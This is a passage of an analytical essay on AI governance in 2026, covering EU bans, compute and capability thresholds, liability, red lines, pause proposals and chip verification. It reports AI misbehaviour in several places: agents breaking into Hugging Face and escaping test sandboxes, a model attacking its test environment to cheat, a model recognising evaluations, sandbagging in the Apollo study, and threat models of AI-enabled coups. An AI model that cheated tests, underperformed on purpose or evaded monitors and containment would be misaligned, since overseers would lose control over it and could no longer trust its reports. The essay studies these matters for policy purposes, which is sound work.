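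| Harm done | Compensation for defective software | AI ethics, and some in AI safety | Comes too late for irreversible harm |

AI ethics researchers tend to prefer limits based on how AI affects people, while AI safety researchers mostly want limits that apply before anyone uses a model.

### Prohibited uses

The best-known bans that AI ethics researchers have won are on facial recognition. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The next year, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition.

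Campaigners objected to facial recognition because of its errors and because it enabled surveillance. A company can reduce the errors by training on better photographs, but the improved system will also be better at identifying everyone who attends a protest. An accuracy standard would not prevent that surveillance, so campaigners asked for a ban. Some cities passed bans, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police officers in San Francisco and Austin had got round them by asking neighbouring forces to run searches.

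The European Union's AI Act extends this approach to 27 countries. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices, which Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) sets out. Police may not use cameras to identify people in public in real time, except in cases such as a specific terrorist threat. Nobody may build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, or use AI to infer people's politics or sexual orientation from their faces. Employers and schools may not use AI to detect emotions. The remaining bans cover social scoring, predicting crime from personal characteristics alone, manipulating people, and exploiting their age or disability. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

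On 2 December 2026 two more bans took effect, one on AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The European Commission had not proposed either ban. Member states and the European Parliament added them in 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They did so after the chatbot Grok briefly let people make sexualised pictures of real women, including Sweden's deputy prime minister.

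In comments to the Council of the EU, Finland opposed adding prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the package, while Ireland supported a ban. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the package also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. People who miss out on jobs because of biased hiring software will therefore wait at least another year for rules that legislators passed in 2024.

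According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the ban on intimate images applies to a provider only if making such images is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. It can therefore cover general image generators as well as apps designed to undress people, if users can reliably get the forbidden images. The ban partly limits what a system can do, which gives developers a reason to test for abuse before release.

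Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes started badly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators due by August 2025, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge a ban, but fines do little to deter anonymous operators abroad. The Commission has sensibly started with companies it can reach. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

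Many AI ethics researchers think a list of forbidden uses is far too narrow. In 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT safer. A company could obey all the EU's bans on certain AI uses while paying such wages, training on artists' work without permission and building ever larger data centres. The same year, researchers from the AI Now Institute and DAIR, including Gebru, argued in *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks* that regulation should cover a model's whole development as well as its applications. The final AI Act goes a little way toward this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, but it does not regulate what data labellers earn.

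AI safety researchers see a different gap, which is that banning harmful uses of AI does not address harm that nobody chose. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had chosen to use them for that, so a ban on using AI to hack companies would not have required the engineers to do anything differently. The Act also exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes, where a failure could be especially dangerous.

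### An amount of computation

Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. For most language models, a good approximation is

computation ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of adjustable settings in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion settings, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

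The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission, try to make the model misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may impose the same duties for a model below the threshold that does. The threshold triggers extra scrutiny but does not prohibit any training.

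AI safety researchers like using training computation as the trigger for limits because a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. It also spares small companies, which cannot afford training runs large enough to reach the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter for identifying models that need closer examination. It does much less for AI ethics, since a program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits may need only as much computation as a laptop can supply.

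Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. The number of years before the capability needs only 10<sup>25</sup> is

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*

If efficiency triples every year, *t* is 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold a year, *t* is about 1.3 years. After that, a developer could build a model with the dangerous capability while staying just under the EU's threshold.

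Nobody knows *g* precisely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At those rates, a tenfold fall in the computation needed would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Tripling each year is close to the central estimate, and a sixfold annual improvement is slightly above the top of the range. Some later estimates are higher.

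The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on a model's size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), concluded that most of the past gains came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If they are right, regulators cannot use one rate for every threshold.

Regulators could keep lowering the threshold as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples every year, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about four years. The Commission already uses 10<sup>23</sup> as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the rule for exceptionally risky models would then cover many ordinary ones. There is also a case for raising the threshold, because companies train larger models every year and last year's frontier model may be harmless once defenders have equally good tools. Whether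 to raise or lower it depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a virus stays dangerous even after better models exist, but one that finds software flaws is most dangerous before the people repairing them have equally good tools.

A count of training computation also misses improvements made after training. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that most of the techniques they studied, such as letting a model use tools, helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain for such thresholds to work. Her criticism is persuasive against a rule that relies on computation alone,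 but weaker against the EU's rule, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

### A measured capability

A limit based on capability applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, however much computation went into it. Such limits are closer to what AI safety researchers care about, and several companies have adopted them for themselves. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

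OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains what the level means. A model is at Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since its training data might have included some of those flaws, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

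In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed.

In those four weeks, the threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, train the model to refuse more harmful requests, and add monitors that stop an agent if it seems to be exceeding its permissions. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It had paused some training that summer because of the Hugging Face break-in, not the threshold.

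But the threshold did not prevent the release of a model with Critical abilities, and OpenAI restarted a large training run for later versions of Astra four days before it confirmed the designation. In practice, "Critical" meant that OpenAI had to be satisfied with its own safeguards before going ahead.

OpenAI's evidence for those safeguards is mixed. In its jailbreaking tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals alone are not enough. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made eight would have a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as monitoring users' accounts.

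OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. However, outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its result less reassuring.

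Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A complete ban on models with Astra's abilities would also have hurt legitimate users, such as hospital engineers who need to find flaws in their network before criminals do. This is a good argument for restricting access instead. But OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient, while standing to profit from the release. AI ethics researchers criticize such arrangements as self-regulation, and the rule that lets OpenAI relax safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them supports that criticism.

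Some AI safety researchers doubt that better tests would solve the problem. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave models an arithmetic exam. Documents the models could read said that a score above 50% would lead their developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far lower than it did when a high score had no such consequence. The experiment was artificial, and the researchers had deliberately given the models a motive to score low. But a capability threshold depends on the model doing its best in the test, and a model that underperformed in arithmetic to avoid losing the skill could do the same in a hacking test. Testers may also fail to find the prompt or tool that brings out an ability.

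### Licences and concentrated power

One alternative to company thresholds is a government licence. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke the agency's safety standards. Such an agency could have examined OpenAI's evidence about Astra and refused a licence.

Critics fear that only the largest companies could afford to qualify for a licence. Researchers concerned with existential risk also have reason to worry about this. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with exclusive control of very advanced AI could use it to seize power, because it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. A strict licence that leaves only one or two companies in the market, supervised by one government, could make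 that easier. The seizure of power might be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

Regulators could reduce this danger by setting standards that any competent company can meet and by licensing several companies, though licensing more companies also creates more chances for an accident. They could give a court or legislature part of the decision, so that the president or prime minister does not control the licences alone. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share access to powerful systems with several independent institutions. These measures would not remove the conflict between preventing accidents and spreading power.

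The American government has so far asked for much less than a licence. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the order, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Early access lets officials prepare for a new model's abilities, but they can't block its release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

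### Paying for harm

Under liability rules, regulators do not have to predict which systems will be dangerous, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to find the problems itself. AI ethics researchers value liability because it keeps responsibility with people and companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a false statement by the airline's chatbot about refunds for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

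That case was easy to prove because the passenger had a screenshot. People rejected by hiring software seldom have such evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, helps some victims. They have to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect. But the directive compensates for death, injury and damage to property or data, not for discrimination alone, so a rejected applicant has to rely on other laws.

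Lawsuits cannot compensate anyone after an extinction. As a partial solution, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent escapes and causes £2 million of damage, and a court finds there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would have caused £100 billion, far more than the company could pay. The expected cost of the larger disaster is £10 million, which the court could add to the £2 million.

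The proposal gives companies a reason to avoid disasters that would bankrupt them. But a court would have to put a number on a kind of risk for which expert estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before the large one. If a system behaved well until it could no longer be stopped, courts would have no earlier case to decide.

### Red lines

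A red line is a use or capability of AI that is prohibited outright. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Kate Crawford, who in 2016 called superintelligence a distraction from the real problems with AI, also signed.

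The organisers' examples mix the concerns of both fields. Some would ban uses of AI, including mass surveillance, social scoring, killing people without meaningful human control, and pretending to users that a chatbot is human. Others would limit what AI systems can do, by barring developers from building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them.

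Both fields could support the call because it does not endorse any particular line and its organisers leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. But defining the lines is most of the difficulty. One example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, including agents that can find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether OpenAI crossed this line with Astra depends almost entirely on whether its restrictions count as control, which OpenAI would say they do but an international inspector might dispute.

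Shortening the list may also leave out some AI ethics concerns. The organisers say the same six dangers kept emerging from their workshops: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and threats to children. Mass surveillance and social scoring are not among the six, although both are among the organisers' examples and all 193 UNESCO member states endorsed a prohibition on them in 2021. Governments may agree more easily about weapons terrorists might use than about surveillance they carry out themselves.

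By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. In November, countries extended their talks on autonomous weapons, a red line that diplomats have discussed for more than a decade. They agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most countries supported work toward a treaty, and campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

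The United States also opposes the wider project. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day the heads of two American AI companies asked the Security Council for international standards. One of them, Dario Amodei, asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, among other things, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). In late November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework to manage AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if governments do as he asks, they will miss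 the red lines campaign's deadline by most of a year.

Narrower agreements have been more successful. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The EU's new bans cover part of what the campaign proposes for children. A company can also maintain its own limits without a treaty. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the American military. However, a customer that is refused can look for another supplier.

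### A rule that serves both fields

Disclosure, incident reports and audits are the three main options for legislators who want support from both the AI ethics and existential risk fields. All three produce information that both a worker's lawyer and a safety researcher could use.

California's 2025 law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and incident reports. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did. The law's definition of risk excludes most of the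 harms that AI ethics studies, such as bias in hiring systems.

Developers in California must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Fast reporting helps only if the law covers the right incidents. California's law covers a loss of control if it kills or injures someone, and deception if a model uses it to evade its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover such an event unless the agents had deceived the company.

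Disclosure and incident reports also let the company decide what to say, whereas an independent auditor can check. If legislators could pass only one of the three, audits would be the best choice for both fields, provided that the legislators learned from New York City's law. Since 2023 the city has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that substantially helps them choose whom to hire, and to publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether their software is covered, and outsiders cannot tell which employers use such software.

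The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes audits of frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, for example for dangerous biological or hacking abilities and for attempts to break into other systems.
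2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the problems are fixed.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reduced its terms to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

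The accord has since become somewhat more definite. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committees review compliance by then. Journalists and legislators can check whether the companies meet these dates. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. A company could hire the auditor with the least demanding test. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her firm sells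 such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

AI ethics researchers also object that the accord lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems as risks, but not discrimination or the treatment of data workers. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. If legislators did so, they could set a common standard, require auditors to publish their findings, impose penalties, and have auditors test for bias as well as dangerous abilities. They would still need separate audits of employers, banks and welfare offices, because an auditor inside OpenAI cannot see which applicants a bank rejects.

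## What a pause would consist of, and the pauses so far

A company could pass every audit and still train more capable models as fast as it could buy chips. Campaigners who find that too dangerous want a pause, which would halt a defined part of AI development for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. Some company heads prefer pacing, which means deliberately slowing development. In September 2026, after Altman and Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, the technology critic Ed Zitron complained that nobody had given "a substantive explanation" of what a slowdown meant, according to a BBC analysis on MyJoyOnline. His complaint was fair, since people use these words for anything from a worldwide ban to a request for more research.

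### Six proposals

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants governments to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It counts a system as more powerful if it has more than 10<sup>12</sup> adjustable settings, if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP), or if developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as software that finds cancer in scans, could continue. All UN member states would sign a treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve new training runs and releases. The pause would last until developers could guarantee safety and the technology was under democratic control, which PauseAI accepts might never happen.

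Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a much narrower halt in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), with five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The developer notifies its rivals, who pause related work.
4. The companies analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

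Developers might do this because of public pressure, a contract between them, a shared auditor or a law.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories.

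Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems.

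*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter said the world currently lacks such tools (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for coordination and did not ask anyone to change pace yet.

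In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to slow down, but said this does not mean halting training. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order: companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | What triggers it | What ends it | Who checks |
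|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Every country | Nothing further | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency |
| Alaga and Schuett | Work related to a dangerous capability | Frontier developers | A failed safety test | Agreed safety thresholds | The public, the companies, an auditor or a regulator |
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Nothing further | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated |
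| MIRI draft | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and some research | Countries in the coalition | The treaty taking effect | A safe way to develop superintelligence | Inspectors who track chips |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on tools not yet developed |
| Amodei | Nothing, but capabilities improve more slowly | Frontier companies, then governments | Nothing further | Not stated | Embedded evaluators |

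PauseAI's reference point is now so old that its pause would stop every frontier developer from training its next model. The MIRI researchers' limit is a tenth as high, measured in FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 38 times as much computation as they would allow.

The conditions for ending a pause are often vaguer than the conditions for starting one. The 2023 letter requested a halt with a fixed length of six months. The superintelligence statement would keep its prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in, but it gives no way to measure either. Scientists are far from a consensus, and nobody has said how large a majority would count as one. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or an opinion poll. The statement does make clear that people who want to build superintelligence have to persuade those who object, because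 the prohibition stays in force while scientists disagree.

Alaga and Schuett's pause starts only after someone finds a danger, so it would interrupt fewer harmless projects than a general halt. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, likewise proposes a treaty under which countries would pause when government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Both plans depend on tests, so they could fail if a model performed below its true ability when tested. PauseAI and the MIRI researchers would instead limit the size of training runs, which avoids this weakness but would also stop some safe models.

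### How to slow down without stopping

Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and set out five principles for American law. Companies would assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, obey a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally, or selling it. A regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

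The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use its newest frontier model to improve the next one. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it later.

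Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short this was. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days under the voluntary rule would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would add up to between 12 and 18 months. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So if Häggström is right about the number of generations, the voluntary rule falls far short of Amodei's aim, and the proposed law would only just reach it.

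Even these totals are probably too high. A company could spend part of each wait on safety tests it would have run anyway, and it could keep using its previous model for research. Anthropic's rule exempts work on alignment and security, and making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable.

OpenAI prefers limits on how capable models become. In an essay of 30 November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company proposed a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically wished for someone who could do something about the pace of AI progress.

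OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for these thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to token *i* before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score.

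Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and developers can track it during training. But it depends on the text and on how a company divides text into tokens, so rivals would need a common unit and a test text that none of them had trained on. A threshold based on perplexity alone would also miss some gains in ability, because training that rewards a model for completing tasks can make it much better at hacking without improving its perplexity.

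### Checking compliance

A government will not stop its own companies for long if it suspects that another government is cheating. Most plans for checking start from chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and few factories can make them. The most computation that a data centre can do is roughly

*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the number of operations each can perform per second, *u* is the share of that speed a developer achieves in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days needs about 3,200 chips. An inspector who knows that a site has only 500 can rule out such a run.

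The MIRI researchers use this logic to set a limit for unmonitored hardware. Their draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Large sites have to prove how they use their chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep full training records. An inspector would then examine randomly chosen chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the records. If a developer misuses 1% of its chips, an inspector who examines 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95).

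This works only for chips that the inspector knows about. Investigators would have to find secret data centres in other ways, such as through electricity use, customs records or payments. PauseAI's list of methods includes energy monitoring, financial intelligence and chips that report their own location. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes protection for whistleblowers, who may be the best source on what a company is doing with hardware it has declared. A large training run involves many engineers, any of whom might talk, though they are less likely to if they have signed agreements that forbid it or live in a country that would imprison them for it.

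The most thorough recent study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, so states don't yet know whether they would withstand a government determined to defeat them.

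Inspectors may also misread what they find. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, admits that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. The same chips can run an old model for customers or train a new one. The MIRI researchers also warn that new methods that need less computation could weaken their treaty.

Counting chips is even less useful for checking Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company that broke the rule would use the same data centre and might run only small experiments, so an outsider would have to see what its researchers asked the model to do. Evaluators embedded in the company could see this if they had enough access. In October, Anthropic agreed to independent assessment by METR, but Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not granted the full employee-like access they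 promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause, and later weakened it. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

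Anthropic explains in the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic would instead publish a roadmap of its safety work and regular reports on risk. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

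The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise it, including if rivals did not make similar commitments. It still had some value, because employees and journalists could have pointed to it if the company had carried on without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to explain itself. The company avoided that embarrassment by dropping the promise before a crisis.

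In June Anthropic asked frontier developers to build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or temporarily stop development if AI began improving itself too quickly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That was too harsh in one respect, since Anthropic delayed a major training run in November without waiting for anyone else.

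### The pauses of 2026

The companies stopped work several times in 2026, mostly after their agents had escaped from test environments or attacked outside systems.

| Company | What it stopped | When | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August | It resumed, and started its largest planned run on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | It resumed after repairing security flaws |
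| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | It shelved the release |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | November to at least January | Still in force in early December |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) on models intended for release. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

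Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. The article also reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power. This shortage may have given the company a reason besides safety to train less for a while.

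OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, and more is publicly known about it than about the others. It began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It found no route that agents could easily have used while hiding from its monitors.

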